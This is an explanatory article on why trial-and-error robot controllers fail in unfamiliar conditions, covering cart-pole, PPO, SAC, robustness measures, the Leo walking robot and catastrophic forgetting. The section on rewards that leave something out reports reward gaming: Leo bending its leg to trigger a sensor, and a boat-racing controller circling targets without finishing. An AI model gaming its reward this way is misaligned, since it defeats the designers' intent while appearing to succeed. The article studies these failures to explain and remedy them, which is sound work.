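# Why robot controllers learned by trial and error fail in unfamiliar conditions, and what forgetting contributes

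## How a robot controller learns by trial and error, and what counts as failure

A robot controller is the rule that turns a robot's sensor readings into its next action, such as the current to send to each motor. Engineers can derive the rule by hand from the physics of the machine, or they can let a program find it by reinforcement learning. The program tries actions on the robot or on a simulated copy, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts the rule to favour actions that led to higher rewards. Kober, Bagnell and Peters explain in *Reinforcement Learning in Robotics* that the designer scores the robot's performance at each step instead of spelling out the solution. The rule is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers called weights.

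Controllers trained by trial and error have learned to walk, fly and handle objects. They can also score well throughout training and then fail on a different floor, with a heavier load or with a slightly inaccurate sensor. This can happen because the training never covered the situation, or because the network could once handle it but lost the ability in later training, which researchers call forgetting. The two failures look the same from outside but need different remedies.

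### A pole on a cart

The standard teaching example goes back to a 1983 paper by Barto, Sutton and Anderson. A pole is hinged to the top of a cart on a track, and the controller must keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, a documentation page for the Gymnasium library of practice tasks, specifies the task. The state, meaning everything about the present that matters for what comes next, consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The action is a push of fixed strength, left or right. Every step earns a reward of 1.

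An episode is one attempt. It starts from four numbers that the simulator draws at random between −0.05 and 0.05, which for the angle means a lean of less than 3°. It ends if the pole leans beyond 12°, the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or 500 steps pass. Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* explains that the library reports a fall as "terminated" and the time limit as "truncated". The library also reports "terminated" when the cart goes out of range. Both kinds of termination count as failures, but reaching the time limit does not.

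Real robots can rarely measure their full state exactly. A single camera frame of the cart would show the pole's angle but not how fast it is tipping, and encoder readings drift. The controller then works from partial, noisy observations and may need a memory of earlier ones.

The return is the total reward of an episode, here simply the number of steps until the end. Many methods shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ slightly below 1, so that the return becomes

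r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

This choice can hide a failure. With γ = 0.99, a full 500-step episode has a discounted return of about 99.3, and an episode in which the pole falls after 300 steps has a return of about 95.1. Anyone watching would call the second episode a failure, but its return is only about 4% lower.

Machine-learning papers call the controller a policy, short for "control policy", as Watson, Urain and colleagues note in *Learning*, and write it π. Given a state, π yields an action or a probability for each possible action. A value function, or critic, is a learned estimate of the return to expect from a state, or from a particular action in that state. Training tries to find the π that maximizes the expected return

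J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where E stands for an average over everything that chance decides. Part of that is the starting state. Another part is what *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls the context: whatever stays fixed within an episode but may differ between episodes, such as the length of the pole, the friction of the track, a bias in the angle sensor, or the reward itself. In the standard cart-pole task the context never varies. There is one cart, one pole and a perfect sensor, and maximizing J puts no pressure on how the controller treats a longer pole.

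The conditions designers choose for training seldom match those the controller meets in use. One reason is that trials on a physical robot are slow and expensive, as Kober and colleagues point out. Much of the training therefore happens in simulation, where small modelling errors can add up to behaviour substantially different from the real robot's, at least in fast-moving tasks.

### Two ways of changing the network

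*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, a policy-gradient method, which shifts the controller's weights directly in the direction that raises the estimated return. PPO works in rounds. In each round, the current controller runs for a fixed number of steps, often on many simulated carts at once. For each push, the program computes an advantage by adding up the discounted rewards that followed, adding the critic's estimate for the state where the run stopped, and subtracting the critic's estimate for the state where the push began. A positive advantage means the push worked out better than expected. The program goes over the batch several times, making pushes with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable, and corrects the critic as well. It then discards the batch and collects a new one.

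Going over one batch several times is risky, because the batch describes the old controller and the weights are moving away from it. PPO therefore limits what a batch can justify. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones, and A its advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)·A )

where "clip" holds ρ within the stated bounds and ε is typically 0.2. Suppose the old controller pushed left half the time in some state, and left turned out well. The objective stops improving once the probability of left reaches 0.6. Schulman and colleagues tested the device on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random controller scores 0 and the best result scores 1. With clipping the average was 0.82. Without it the average was −0.39, worse than random, because on one task (a running two-legged "cheetah") the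 unclipped updates ended in a very bad controller. Too large a step on good data can evidently wreck a controller, even when nothing about the task has changed.

Soft actor-critic, or SAC, keeps its old trials. The version that Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) describe in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* is for actions on a continuous scale, so imagine that the cart's motor now takes any force from full left to full right. After each step the program stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state in a replay buffer. It then draws a random sample from the buffer, old and recent steps mixed together, and adjusts two critics, Q₁ and Q₂, towards the target

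r + γ[ min(Q₁, Q₂) − α log π ]

in which the critics rate the next state and an action that the current controller would take there. The last term is a bonus for acting unpredictably, with weight α, and it keeps the controller exploring. Next the program shifts the controller towards actions that the critics rate highly, with the same bonus. The critic values inside the target come from slow-moving copies, which steadies the process. There are two critics because training a controller towards the highest estimate also steers it towards overestimates, and taking the smaller of two estimates dampens that.

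PPO is on-policy, meaning it learns only from trials that the current controller has just made, while SAC is off-policy and also learns from trials by earlier controllers. This reuse greatly reduces the practice needed. Haarnoja and colleagues used SAC to train a small four-legged robot, the Minitaur, to walk in the real world in about 400 episodes, or two hours. But learning from old data with neural networks is hard to keep stable, which is why SAC needs its paired critics and their slowly updated copies. The buffer also matters for forgetting because it stores old trials outside the network, and training keeps correcting the network against them as long as they remain there.

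### Frozen, or still learning

Once a robot is deployed, its makers can freeze the controller's weights or let training continue. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (Sanati, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes a similar distinction in its theory. In "inference mode", a learner may update a counter or a store of data, but nothing that alters its predictions, while in "learning mode" everything may change.

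Forgetting can damage a frozen controller only during training, before its network is fixed. If late training weakened its handling of steep angles, the deployed robot keeps that weakness, and use makes it neither better nor worse. But its test results stay valid as long as the hardware and conditions don't change. A controller that keeps learning after deployment can adjust to a worn bearing or correct an old weakness. However, any update may also damage a skill it showed in an earlier test, and because the update changes the network, the results of that test may no longer apply.

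A controller with frozen weights can still adapt within an episode if its network keeps a memory of recent steps. For example, it can respond to signs that the current pole is heavy by adjusting how hard it pushes.

### Departures from training

Suppose someone bumps the cart, leaving the pole leaning 10° and the cart near the end of the track. The physics is the same as in training, and so is the right push for every state. If the controller fails, it may be because training visited such states too rarely for the network to learn the right push. New starting states can cause failure in the same way, so they belong in the same category as bumps.

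With a longer pole or a biased angle sensor, the same four readings may call for a different push. More practice with the old pole will not help. A controller without memory cannot tell from one set of readings which pole it is balancing, so it can at best settle on pushes that suit both. Changes in physics and sensing can differ greatly in their effects. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a large pretrained network that inserts a battery into a computer mouse. It kept 95% of its normal performance under the strongest change of gravity they tested, but only 33% under the strongest image blur. In one of their simulated locomotion tasks, delayed actions reduced the score by about two-thirds, because a balancing robot that reacts late falls over.

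A new task changes what counts as success. If the cart must now keep the pole up while parking at a mark near the end of the track, a controller that holds it perfectly at the centre fails. The reward may also need rewriting. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car to park with a reward designed for perpendicular bays. The reward carried over well to diagonal bays but failed for parallel parking, partly because it penalized a car that stood correctly in the space but faced the other way.

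Other papers classify disturbances differently. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a set of test tasks, sorts them by whether they enter through the observation, the action or the environment. Chen and colleagues use six sources (dynamics, observations, actions, rewards or costs, timing, and the meaning of the scene) and count an outside push as a change of dynamics. Sorting by source is useful for building a simulator. For explaining a failure, it matters more whether the right action for a given sensor reading has changed, and a push doesn't change it.

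### What counts as failure

Two cart-pole controllers can have nearly the same average return but very different failure rates. A controller that keeps the pole up for all 500 steps in 99 episodes out of 100, and drops it after 20 steps in the other, has an average return of 495.2 and fails in 1% of episodes. One that drops the pole at step 495 every time has an average return of 495 and fails in every episode.

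A controller with a good average return can still fail on rare occasions. This is a separate problem from a low average return, and the usual training curve shows only the low average. Detecting rare failures requires estimating the failure probability, the chance that an episode drawn from stated conditions ends in failure. When that probability is small, estimating it takes a great many trials. The result also depends on how failure is defined. Chen and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to open a drawer while keeping the strain on its joints within a limit. Two methods reached the same task performance, 99.6%, but one stayed within the limit in 84% of episodes and the other in none.

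The remaining error is catastrophic forgetting, the sharp loss of something a network had learned, caused by further training on other data. It happens because the same weights serve many situations, so a change made for one alters the output in others. Nolle and colleagues trained controllers on four kinds of parking space in turn, for 500,000 steps each, and kept testing them on all four. PPO's success at perpendicular parking collapsed soon after the switch to diagonal spaces. SAC's success lasted until about step 1.25 million. Its buffer held a million steps, so by then newer trials had overwritten about half of the perpendicular ones. When the researchers mixed the four tasks from the start, each method did about as well on each task as it had when trained on that task alone, which shows that the forgetting came from the order of training and not from a lack of network capacity.

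Some researchers define forgetting as drift in the weights, and others as a decline on earlier tasks, which they measure in several ways. Sanati and colleagues object to both approaches because weights can change without any loss, and a learner can lose knowledge with no immediate effect on its score. They propose measuring lost predictive information instead. For a robot, the decline in performance is what does the harm, but they are right that a steady score does not rule out forgetting. A bad score is also not enough to establish forgetting, because the controller may never have done better. If it drops a pole at 10°, it has forgotten something only if an earlier version kept that pole up, which engineers can check if they saved earlier copies.

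Robustness is how well a controller keeps working, on a stated measure, when conditions differ from those of training by a stated amount. The word has several uses. *DyPNIPP* (2024), a paper on route planning for robots that gather data, mentions resistance to adversarial attack and to shifts in the data, but uses the word for resistance to general variation in the environment. Which controller counts as more robust can depend on the measure. For example, if one controller averages 500 steps with each of nine pole lengths and 50 with a tenth, while another averages 400 with each of the ten, the first has the higher mean, 455 against 400, but the second has a much better worst case. In the classical theory of robust control problems, the designer maximizes the worst-case return over a set of conditions. Another popular measure, the generalization gap, is the return in training minus the return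 in test conditions. It can also mislead, because a controller that pushes at random has a gap of about zero.

Chen and colleagues compared methods designed for robustness with ordinary ones at four levels of disturbance, scoring them on a scale of roughly 0 to 100. The robust group led by 10.3 points at the mildest level and by 5.1 at the strongest, and both groups did worse as the disturbance grew. The kind of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did best. These scores are averages over many conditions, so they don't show how each method did in its worst one.

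A claim that a controller is robust conveys little without numbers. Haarnoja and colleagues trained a walking robot only on flat ground, and it then went up and down a slope, pushed through wooden blocks and descended steps. They credit the bonus for unpredictable action, but they do not report the slope's steepness or a success rate, and they did not test a robot trained without the bonus on the same course. For the cart, a checkable version of "robust to pole length" could be that the pole stays up for 500 steps in at least 99 out of 100 episodes, for every length from half to twice the one in training, with starts within 0.05 and exact sensors.

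## From the first learning robots onward: how trial and error leaves mistakes in a controller

Few robots learned on their own hardware before the 2010s. Schuitema (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning on autonomous humanoid robots*, counted only about ten worldwide that updated their controllers while carrying out their task. Most of those made one decision per footstep, or per manoeuvre lasting 1 to 10 seconds, and many relied on a structure that engineers had programmed. Schuitema's group at Delft University of Technology built a two-legged robot, Leo, to learn with much less help. Leo stands about 50 cm tall and weighs 1.7 kg, and a boom keeps it from falling sideways. Its controller set the voltages of three motors 30 times a second, choosing among 343 combinations.

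Learning by trial and error quickly broke the robot's hardware. Under a conventional programmed controller, an early version of Leo walked for 8 hours, took 43,000 steps and fell 30 times before it broke. When it was learning to walk, it lasted about 5 minutes. Elastic couplings between the motors and the joints later raised that to about 30 minutes. The group's simulator indicated that Leo would need at least 5,000 falls to learn walking from scratch, so Schuitema had the programmed controller walk the robot for the first few minutes while the learning program estimated values from the results. The learning program then took over. After 4.5 hours, with a repair about every half hour, Leo walked roughly as well as under the programmed controller. The repairs were so costly that Schuitema ran the experiment only once.

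Trial and error can cause visible damage to a robot, such as broken gears. It also leaves mistakes in the controller, even in simulation, where nothing breaks.

### Random actions

A learner has to try actions other than the one it currently rates best. Leo made 30 decisions a second and chose randomly 5% of the time, so it took about 1.5 random actions per second, or roughly one per footstep. A random action can suddenly reverse a motor, making the gear teeth lose contact, cross the small gap between them and strike the other side. In *Learning while preventing mechanical failure due to random motions*, Meijdam (2013) calculated the wear from these impacts and looked for ways to learn that cause less. Allowing only small changes from the previous action worked, as did smoothing the motor commands. In simulation, Leo's predicted time between failures could rise 108-fold with about the same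 learning performance.

Koryakovskiy (2018), in *Safer reinforcement learning for robotics*, counted falls as well as gear wear. He compared nine ways of choosing actions on a simulated Leo, with 50 training runs each. Five of them show the pattern:

| How the robot chose its actions | Gear replacements | Falls | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the action rated best | 69 | 1,984 | 1,908 |
| A random action 5% of the time | 79 | 3,529 | 2,109 |
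| The same, with only small changes from the previous action | 1.9 | 5,099 | 1,824 |
| Slowly varying noise added to every action | 58 | 15,919 | 3,501 |
| Slowly varying noise, with small changes only | 2.9 | 12,435 | 2,811 |

None of the nine minimized both kinds of damage. Koryakovskiy attributes this to the small-change rule, which forbids the sudden motor reversal that catching a stumble may require. The robot in the first row never took a deliberately random action but still wore out 69 gears. Its value estimates started as random numbers, and Meijdam points out that this alone produces random early motions.

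The noise used in training also affects the gait Leo learns. After learning with slowly varying noise, Leo lifted its swinging leg higher, and the leg was moving at 0.87 metres per second just before it landed, compared with 0.66 after learning with occasional random actions. Koryakovskiy expects harder landings to do more damage, so the gait with the highest return in the table may damage the robot in ways the gear figures do not include.

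### States the controller seldom visits

A reinforcement learner collects its own training data, so the data describe the places where its current controller goes. Early in training on the cart-pole task, the pole falls constantly and the program records many steep angles, at a time when its estimates are still poor. As the controller improves, the pole stays near upright and steep angles become rare. What the network does at those angles then depends on a few old trials and on whatever carries over from its training at other angles. (It can also lose a skill it once had there.)

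The proofs that such learning finds the best controller assume that the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often. Schuitema notes that Leo's training did not meet this condition, and that individual simulated runs tended to settle on one gait and stop improving. As a shortcut, Leo first learned by observing a programmed controller, but in simulation it walked worse than that controller for some time after the learned one took over. Schuitema attributes this to the small number of updates during the observation period, and notes that the estimates may be inaccurate for actions the programmed controller rarely took.

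An obvious remedy is to push the robot during training so that it practises recovering. In *The Effects of Large Disturbances on On-Line Reinforcement Learning*, Schuitema, Caarls and colleagues tested how pushes affect learning in a very simple simulated walker, which had two rigid legs joined at the hip and descended a gentle slope. The walker received a reward of 50 per metre and lost 1 per decision and 50 per fall. About once every six footsteps, a push changed the speed of the standing leg by roughly 25% to 100%.

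After equal practice, a walker that learned from every step performed only about half as well as one that skipped the update whenever a push occurred. The pushes disrupted learning because the program rates an action by what follows it. If a good step happens to come before a push and a fall, the program lowers its estimate of that step. Faulty sensor readings and late decisions that occurred as often as the pushes had no detectable effect.

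When the researchers also pushed the walkers during testing, the one that had been pushed in training but skipped those updates did slightly better than one that had trained undisturbed, because it had visited more unusual states and learned to recover from them. However, it relied on a signal from the simulator to know when a push had occurred, and a real robot would have to detect pushes itself. Also, when the researchers gradually reduced the size of the updates, the walker that learned from every step eventually caught up, so part of the harm came from updates that stayed too large for the bad luck to average out.

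### Estimates built on estimates

Leo learned with a method called SARSA. After each step, SARSA corrects its estimate Q of how much return to expect from action a in state s:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[ r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and α sets the size of the correction. The target, r + γQ(s′, a′), combines a real reward with an estimate that came from earlier estimates. Meijdam calls this "guessing based on a guess". Using an estimate lets the controller learn before an episode ends, but an error at s′ spreads to s, and then to the states that lead to s.

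A closely related method, Q-learning, replaces Q(s′, a′) with the highest estimate for any action in s′. This makes the estimates too high, because taking the maximum favors estimates with positive errors, even when the individual errors average out to zero. Suppose two actions are both worth exactly 10, and each estimate is 1 too high or 1 too low with equal chance. The higher of the two estimates is 11 in three cases out of four and 9 in the fourth, so on average it is 10.5. With ten such actions, the average is almost 11.

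The excess then carries over into the estimates for earlier states. If the task never ended and every later state had fresh errors like those of the two actions, the overestimate would grow to 0.5γ/(1 − γ), or 49.5 for γ = 0.99. It usually stays far smaller in practice because the controller tries the overrated action, gets less than expected and corrects the estimate. The controller may never make that correction in states it rarely visits.

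Training a controller towards the critic's highest ratings has much the same effect. TD3 (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) counters it as SAC does, by using the lower of two critics' ratings. In the example, suppose the controller picks the action that one critic rates higher, at 10.5 on average. If the second critic's errors are independent, the lower of the two ratings for that action averages 9.75. This estimate is slightly too low, which usually does less harm than one that is too high, because the controller steers away from underrated actions. In practice the correction is weaker, because both critics learn from the same data and share some of their errors. TD3 also updates the controller less often than the critics, and it adds a little noise to the next action in the target to reduce the effect of narrow spikes in a critic's ratings.

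### Swings between updates and between runs

A controller that produces its own training data can be slow to recover from a bad update because, as Dasagi, Bruce and colleagues (2019) point out in *Ctrl-Z*, a controller that gets worse also collects worse data. They demonstrated this on simulated robots with DDPG, the single-critic method that TD3 improved on. With updates twice the recommended size, performance could collapse and take a long time to return.

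They remedy this by going back to an earlier copy of the controller. After every 30 training episodes, the program tests the current controller for 20 episodes and compares its returns with those of each saved copy. Each comparison gives 400 pairs of returns, and ρ is the share of pairs in which the current controller did better. If ρ falls below 0.1 for any saved copy, training resumes from the copy that beat the current controller most clearly. This improved DDPG in five of six tasks but made no significant difference to TD3, which was already fairly stable.

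Such a test catches collapses but can miss rare failures. A new controller that beats an old copy in 19 test episodes and crashes in the twentieth has a ρ of 0.95, which counts strongly in its favour even though it crashed in 5% of its episodes. If it crashed only once in 1,000 episodes, about 2% of 20-episode tests would include a crash.

Repeating the same training with a different random seed, the number that determines all the random choices in a run, can also produce a different controller. Leo learned a slightly different way of walking each time. Koryakovskiy's figures suggest that runs with similar returns can still differ in ways that matter. Across 50 runs of the method in the last row of the table, the average return was known to within 6% at 95% confidence, but the average predicted gear life after training was known only to within 66%. The reward was for fast, energy-efficient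 walking and did not include gear wear, so training did not directly push the runs toward similar gear life.

### A reward that leaves something out

The true reward for a task is often simple, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Booth, Knox and colleagues explain that such rewards are hard to learn from because they come rarely, so experts typically replace them with more frequent ones designed by trial and error. These replacements can reward the wrong behavior.

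In one experiment, Leo had to place its foot on a step, and the reward required contact at both heel and toe. The toe sensor was broken and always registered contact, so Leo learned to bend its leg backwards until the heel sensor hit its own torso. While learning to walk, Leo could collect reward for forward movement by stretching out a leg and immediately falling. Schuitema set the penalty for a fall at 125, more than Leo could earn this way.

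OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing game in which the score came from hitting targets along the course. The trained controller circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored on average 20% higher than human players without finishing the race. DeepMind (2020) notes that extra rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that they add reward for progress and subtract the same amount when that progress is lost, apart from discounting. Going round in a circle then earns no extra reward.

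### A crash once in 1,000 episodes

A reward can also mention the failure and still make it worthwhile. Suppose a robot can choose between a safe gait and a slightly faster, risky one. The risky gait earns 0.5 more per episode but crashes once in 1,000 episodes, at a cost of 200. Its expected gain is

0.5 − 200/1,000 = 0.3

so training that maximizes the average return prefers it. More data or a better network would only make that choice more reliable. If the engineers want the safe gait, the crash has to cost more than 500.

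Suppose they set the crash penalty at 1,000, which makes the risky gait worse by 0.5 on average. Training may still favour that gait for a while, because a batch of 500 episodes has about a 61% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of containing no crash, and in every such batch the risky gait looks better by 0.5. PPO's clipping can make this worse, because a crash with a very large penalty may then change the controller little more than one with a small penalty, while each crash-free batch moves it back towards the risky gait.

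With the original crash penalty of 200, the risky gait appears better even in a batch with exactly one crash, by 0.5 − 200/500 = 0.1. It appears worse only in batches with two or more crashes, which are about 9% of all batches.

Some combinations of heavy penalties for time and energy made Schuitema's simulated robot Leo take at least five times as long to learn, because they hindered its first footsteps.

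### Good averages, proved failures

Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, searched for failures hidden by a good average return. They used two simulated tasks, swinging a pendulum up and holding it there, and doing the same with a pole on a cart. For each task they trained a deep network with TD3, then fitted much simpler controllers to its behaviour and tuned them for average return. Some were small networks with 10 or 25 neurons. Others were short formulas, known as symbolic controllers, which engineers may prefer because people can read them. For the pendulum they also tested a formula that Landajuela and colleagues had published.

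A simulator advances in small time steps and can calculate each step using one of several schemes. The scheme used in training updates the pendulum's speed and then moves the pendulum at the new speed, while an alternative moves it at the old speed. Both approximate the same physics. Cyranka and colleagues measured average returns under each scheme over 100 episodes of 200 steps, where 0 is perfect. They also ran an evolutionary search for the starting states that led to the worst returns over 1,000 steps.

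| Pendulum controller | Average, training scheme | Average, other scheme | Worst found, training scheme | Worst found, other scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep network | −149 | −138 | −426 | −401 |
| 10-neuron network | −157 | −304 | −927 | −747 |
| Published formula | −150 | −703 | −874 | −5,391 |

The deep network and the published formula have nearly equal averages under the training scheme, but the formula's average is about five times worse under the other scheme. The team's own formulas averaged −165 and −207 in training conditions, yet the search found a start with a return of −9,869.6, which is exactly what a pendulum would score by hanging straight down for all 1,000 steps.

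A computed trajectory might be an artefact of rounding, so the researchers proved that many of the bad ones exist. They used interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain the true value. For some trajectories it was enough to run the simulator with ranges and check that the pendulum stayed away from its target at every step. To show that a motion repeats forever, they wrote a candidate cycle as a list of states X. The function G(X) measures how far each state is from the one the simulator computes from its predecessor, so an exact cycle has G(X) = 0. They then considered

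T(X) = X − A·G(X)

where A is approximately the inverse of G's derivative. If T maps a small region around the candidate into itself and brings all the points in it closer together, a standard theorem guarantees exactly one true cycle in that region.

The published formula has proved cycles, in which the pendulum keeps turning over and never settles. Tests with the training scheme and its time step of 0.05 seconds found no such cycles, but they exist under the same scheme at steps of 0.01 seconds and below. With steps of 0.001 seconds, one turn takes about 1.9 seconds. Shorter steps simulate a real pendulum more accurately, so coarse simulation may have hidden the flaw, although in these tests shorter steps also made the controller act more often. One of the team's own formulas had a proved cycle even under the exact training settings.

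The cart-pole results were similar. One formula kept the pole almost upright while the cart moved away faster and faster, which a reward based only on the pole's angle does not penalize. The original task ends the episode when the cart goes too far, but the researchers switched that rule off for their search. They also proved that the deep network had cycles, though these were mild, with the pole swaying close to upright. Its worst trajectories appeared when the researchers halved the time step. They found those numerically but did not prove them, because the ranges grow too wide when they pass through a large network many times.

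Overall, the simple formulas had more bad trajectories than the deep networks, and worse ones, while the small networks were generally in between. Cyranka and colleagues conjecture that robustness increases with the number of parameters. The experiment cannot isolate the effect of parameter count, because the small controllers were also copies of the deep network, fitted to a sample of its training states. The proofs show that a bad trajectory exists but do not give a probability of failure, and the search looked for the worst trajectories.

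### Training for the worst outcomes

Controllers with equal scores can still differ in risk, as in the drawer-opening test by Chen and colleagues. One response is to train for the best worst-case return, where the worst case is the lowest return that could occur. This rules out the risky gait, however rare the crash. But if every gait could conceivably end in a fall, a worst-case objective may not distinguish between them, or it may favour standing still.

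A less extreme choice is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, the average return over a chosen fraction of the worst episodes. Take the original risky gait, with a crash cost of 200, and set the safe gait's return at 0 in every episode. The worst 1% of 1,000 risky episodes consists of one crash, at −199.5, and nine ordinary episodes at 0.5. Their average is −19.5, so the safe gait scores higher. Over the worst half of episodes, the average is 0.1 and the risky gait again scores higher. The switch comes at 40%, and the designer must choose the fraction because the mathematics doesn't determine it. Koryakovskiy warns that risk-sensitive methods add such parameters and can produce overly pessimistic controllers.

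Schuitema tried estimating the value of large penalties separately from that of other rewards. The penalty estimate used a coarse division of the states, so a single fall taught the robot to avoid a whole region of states. The estimate for the other rewards used a finer division. In simulation, Leo needed 47% fewer falls to reach 63% of its final performance, and the simple two-legged walker needed 26% fewer.

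These methods change how much a crash counts, but only if the training data contains one. In the 61% of batches without a crash, the worst 1% of the risky gait's episodes still score 0.5 better than the safe gait's, so CVaR favours the risky gait, just as the average does. Correcting this takes more episodes or a way to make the crash happen more often in training.

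## From 2016: forgetting disasters while learning a single task

Even a controller that has crashed often enough to learn to avoid crashes can forget how. As it improves, its training data contains fewer crashes, and later updates can undo what it learned. Researchers began to describe this cycle in 2016, building on earlier findings that networks can lose old knowledge abruptly and that practising on stored experience helps prevent the loss.

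### How new training changes old answers

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a 1989 experiment in which McCloskey and Cohen trained a small network on addition. The network trained on the 17 single-digit sums that include a 1 until it got them all right, then trained on the 17 that include a 2. Its score on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget the first, but gradually.

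French adds that such a network can often relearn the lost answers very quickly, although some losses are more severe. Quick relearning helps little if the network has forgotten how to avoid a crash, because the robot may have to crash again to relearn it.

The cause is the shared weights. Lan, Vasan and Mahmood (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions*, express their effect in a formula. Suppose a network f gives a wrong output for input x′, and training corrects it with a small step of size α. The output for any other input x then changes by approximately

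−α · L′ · ⟨∇f(x), ∇f(x′)⟩

Here L′ is the slope of the error at x′, and ∇f(x) lists how strongly each weight affects the output for x. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The old answer stays about the same only if this sum is close to zero.

A very crude value estimate for the cart-pole task shows the effect. Let f = w₁ + w₂θ, where θ is the pole's lean in degrees, so ∇f is the list (1, θ). For a correction made at 1°, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2 at 1° itself and 1 + 10 = 11 at 10°. A correction that raises the estimate by 1 at 1° therefore raises it by 11/2 = 5.5 at 10°, although the program has learned nothing new about steep angles.

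Deep networks are far more flexible, but correcting their output for one input still spreads changes to others. Lan and colleagues trained a network to reproduce a sine curve and then retrained it to change a single point. With a standard type of unit, the whole curve moved. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) calls such changes "churn" when they occur on inputs outside the training batch. This spreading also lets a network respond sensibly in states it has never visited, so removing it completely would do harm.

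### Replaying old experience

*Reinforcement Learning for Robots Using Neural Networks* (Lin, 1993) describes the problem in simulated robots. If a robot explores one part of its surroundings for a long time, its network typically forgets what it learned about the rest and has to relearn it. Lin's remedy was experience replay, the origin of the replay buffer in SAC. Lin also argued that discarding an experience after one use is wasteful, because some experiences are rare and others, such as those involving damage, are costly to obtain.

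However, Lin advised keeping only recent experiences because older ones contain many bad actions. Lin also advised skipping any stored action that the current controller would be unlikely to choose. Repeated training on bad actions can distort the estimates for other actions through the shared weights, and Lin reasoned that a robot does not need precise estimates for bad actions.

Lin's rule is risky when applied to crashes. Once a robot has learned not to drive off a ledge, it rarely chooses that action, so the program would stop replaying it. This does no harm as long as the network's estimate of the action's value stays low, but without replay, nothing in the training data keeps it low.

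### Crashes that become too rare

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first version 2016) describes how forgetting leads to repeated crashes in the deep Q-network (DQN), which combines Q-learning with a deep network and a replay buffer. Early in training the controller crashes often, so the buffer holds many crashes and the network learns low values for the actions that lead to them. As the controller improves, crashes become rare, and uneventful steps gradually replace the old crashes in the buffer. Updates for ordinary states then shift the estimates for dangerous ones, with little or no data to correct them. Eventually a dangerous action again has the highest estimated value, and the controller takes it and crashes.

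A larger penalty for crashing does not solve this, because the penalty leaves the buffer along with the crash. Keeping every step forever does not solve it either, because crashes then make up an ever smaller share of the samples.

Some arithmetic shows how quickly crashes become scarce. Take a buffer of 1,000,000 steps and a program that draws 256 of them at random for each update. While the controller crashes once per 1,000 steps, the buffer holds about 1,000 crash samples, and one turns up about every four updates. When the rate has fallen to one crash per 100,000 steps and the buffer has refilled, it holds 10. The average number of crash samples per batch is then

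256 × 10/1,000,000 = 0.00256

or one about every 390 updates. In between, the network trains on roughly 100,000 samples without a crash. At one crash per million steps, the buffer contains no crash at all about 37% of the time, if crashes occur independently. A robot that makes 50 decisions a second overwrites the entire buffer in about five and a half hours.

PPO has no such buffer, so whatever its controller has learned about crashes exists only in the weights.

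Lipton and colleagues built a simple task, Adventure Seeker, to demonstrate the cycle. A player stands on a hill that rises to the right and moves left or right in small, slightly random steps. The reward increases with height, but a player who goes too far uphill falls off the edge. The best rule is to go right below some height and left above it. DQN quickly learned to avoid the edge, but with further training it came to always move right. Lipton and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the reward, because it rises all the way up to the edge, and a network that extends this pattern to nearby states will overestimate the value of the edge itself.

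In the cart-pole task, DQN settled at a constant failure rate. The cycle makes a steady rate plausible, because each crash supplies data that helps prevent the next few.

### A separate memory for danger

Lipton and colleagues' remedy, called intrinsic fear, keeps a separate record of the states that lead to crashes. Whenever the controller crashes, the program copies the last few states before the crash into a danger buffer, which it never overwrites. The number copied is the fear radius. Earlier states of the episode go into a safe buffer. A second network, the fear model F, learns to estimate the probability that a state will soon lead to a crash. Half of its training samples come from each buffer, so danger states stay common in its training even when crashes become rare.

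The program then changes the target for Q-learning to

r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

where the maximum is over all actions a′ in the next state s′, and λ, the fear factor, sets the size of the penalty. The authors omit the discount factor here. Because the penalty applies to every state that F considers dangerous, the controller does not have to crash again to be reminded.

A penalty could also make the controller too cautious, reducing the reward it earns. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on that loss, assuming that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the best controller for the original task spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states. A controller that is optimal under the changed rewards then earns at most λε less per step, on average, than the best controller. This is because penalties would lower the best controller's average score by at most λε. The optimal controller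 under the changed rewards scores at least as well with penalties included, and removing the penalties cannot lower its score.

For Adventure Seeker they used λ = 40. If the best controller spends 0.1% of its time in danger states, adding the fear penalty lowers the average reward by at most 0.04 per step. At 2.5% the bound is 1, which is the full range of the reward, so it guarantees nothing. The theorem does not limit the number of crashes, and it assumes an accurate fear model and a controller that is optimal for the changed rewards, which DQN may fail to find.

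In Adventure Seeker, every controller with intrinsic fear stopped crashing within 14 episodes. In the cart-pole task, the results depended on the fear radius. With a radius of five steps, some runs survived for millions of steps and others failed often. In the runs that failed often, the fear model signalled danger only in the last five steps, too late to keep the pole from falling. Lipton and colleagues therefore used a radius of 20 steps, and the method then did far better than plain DQN.

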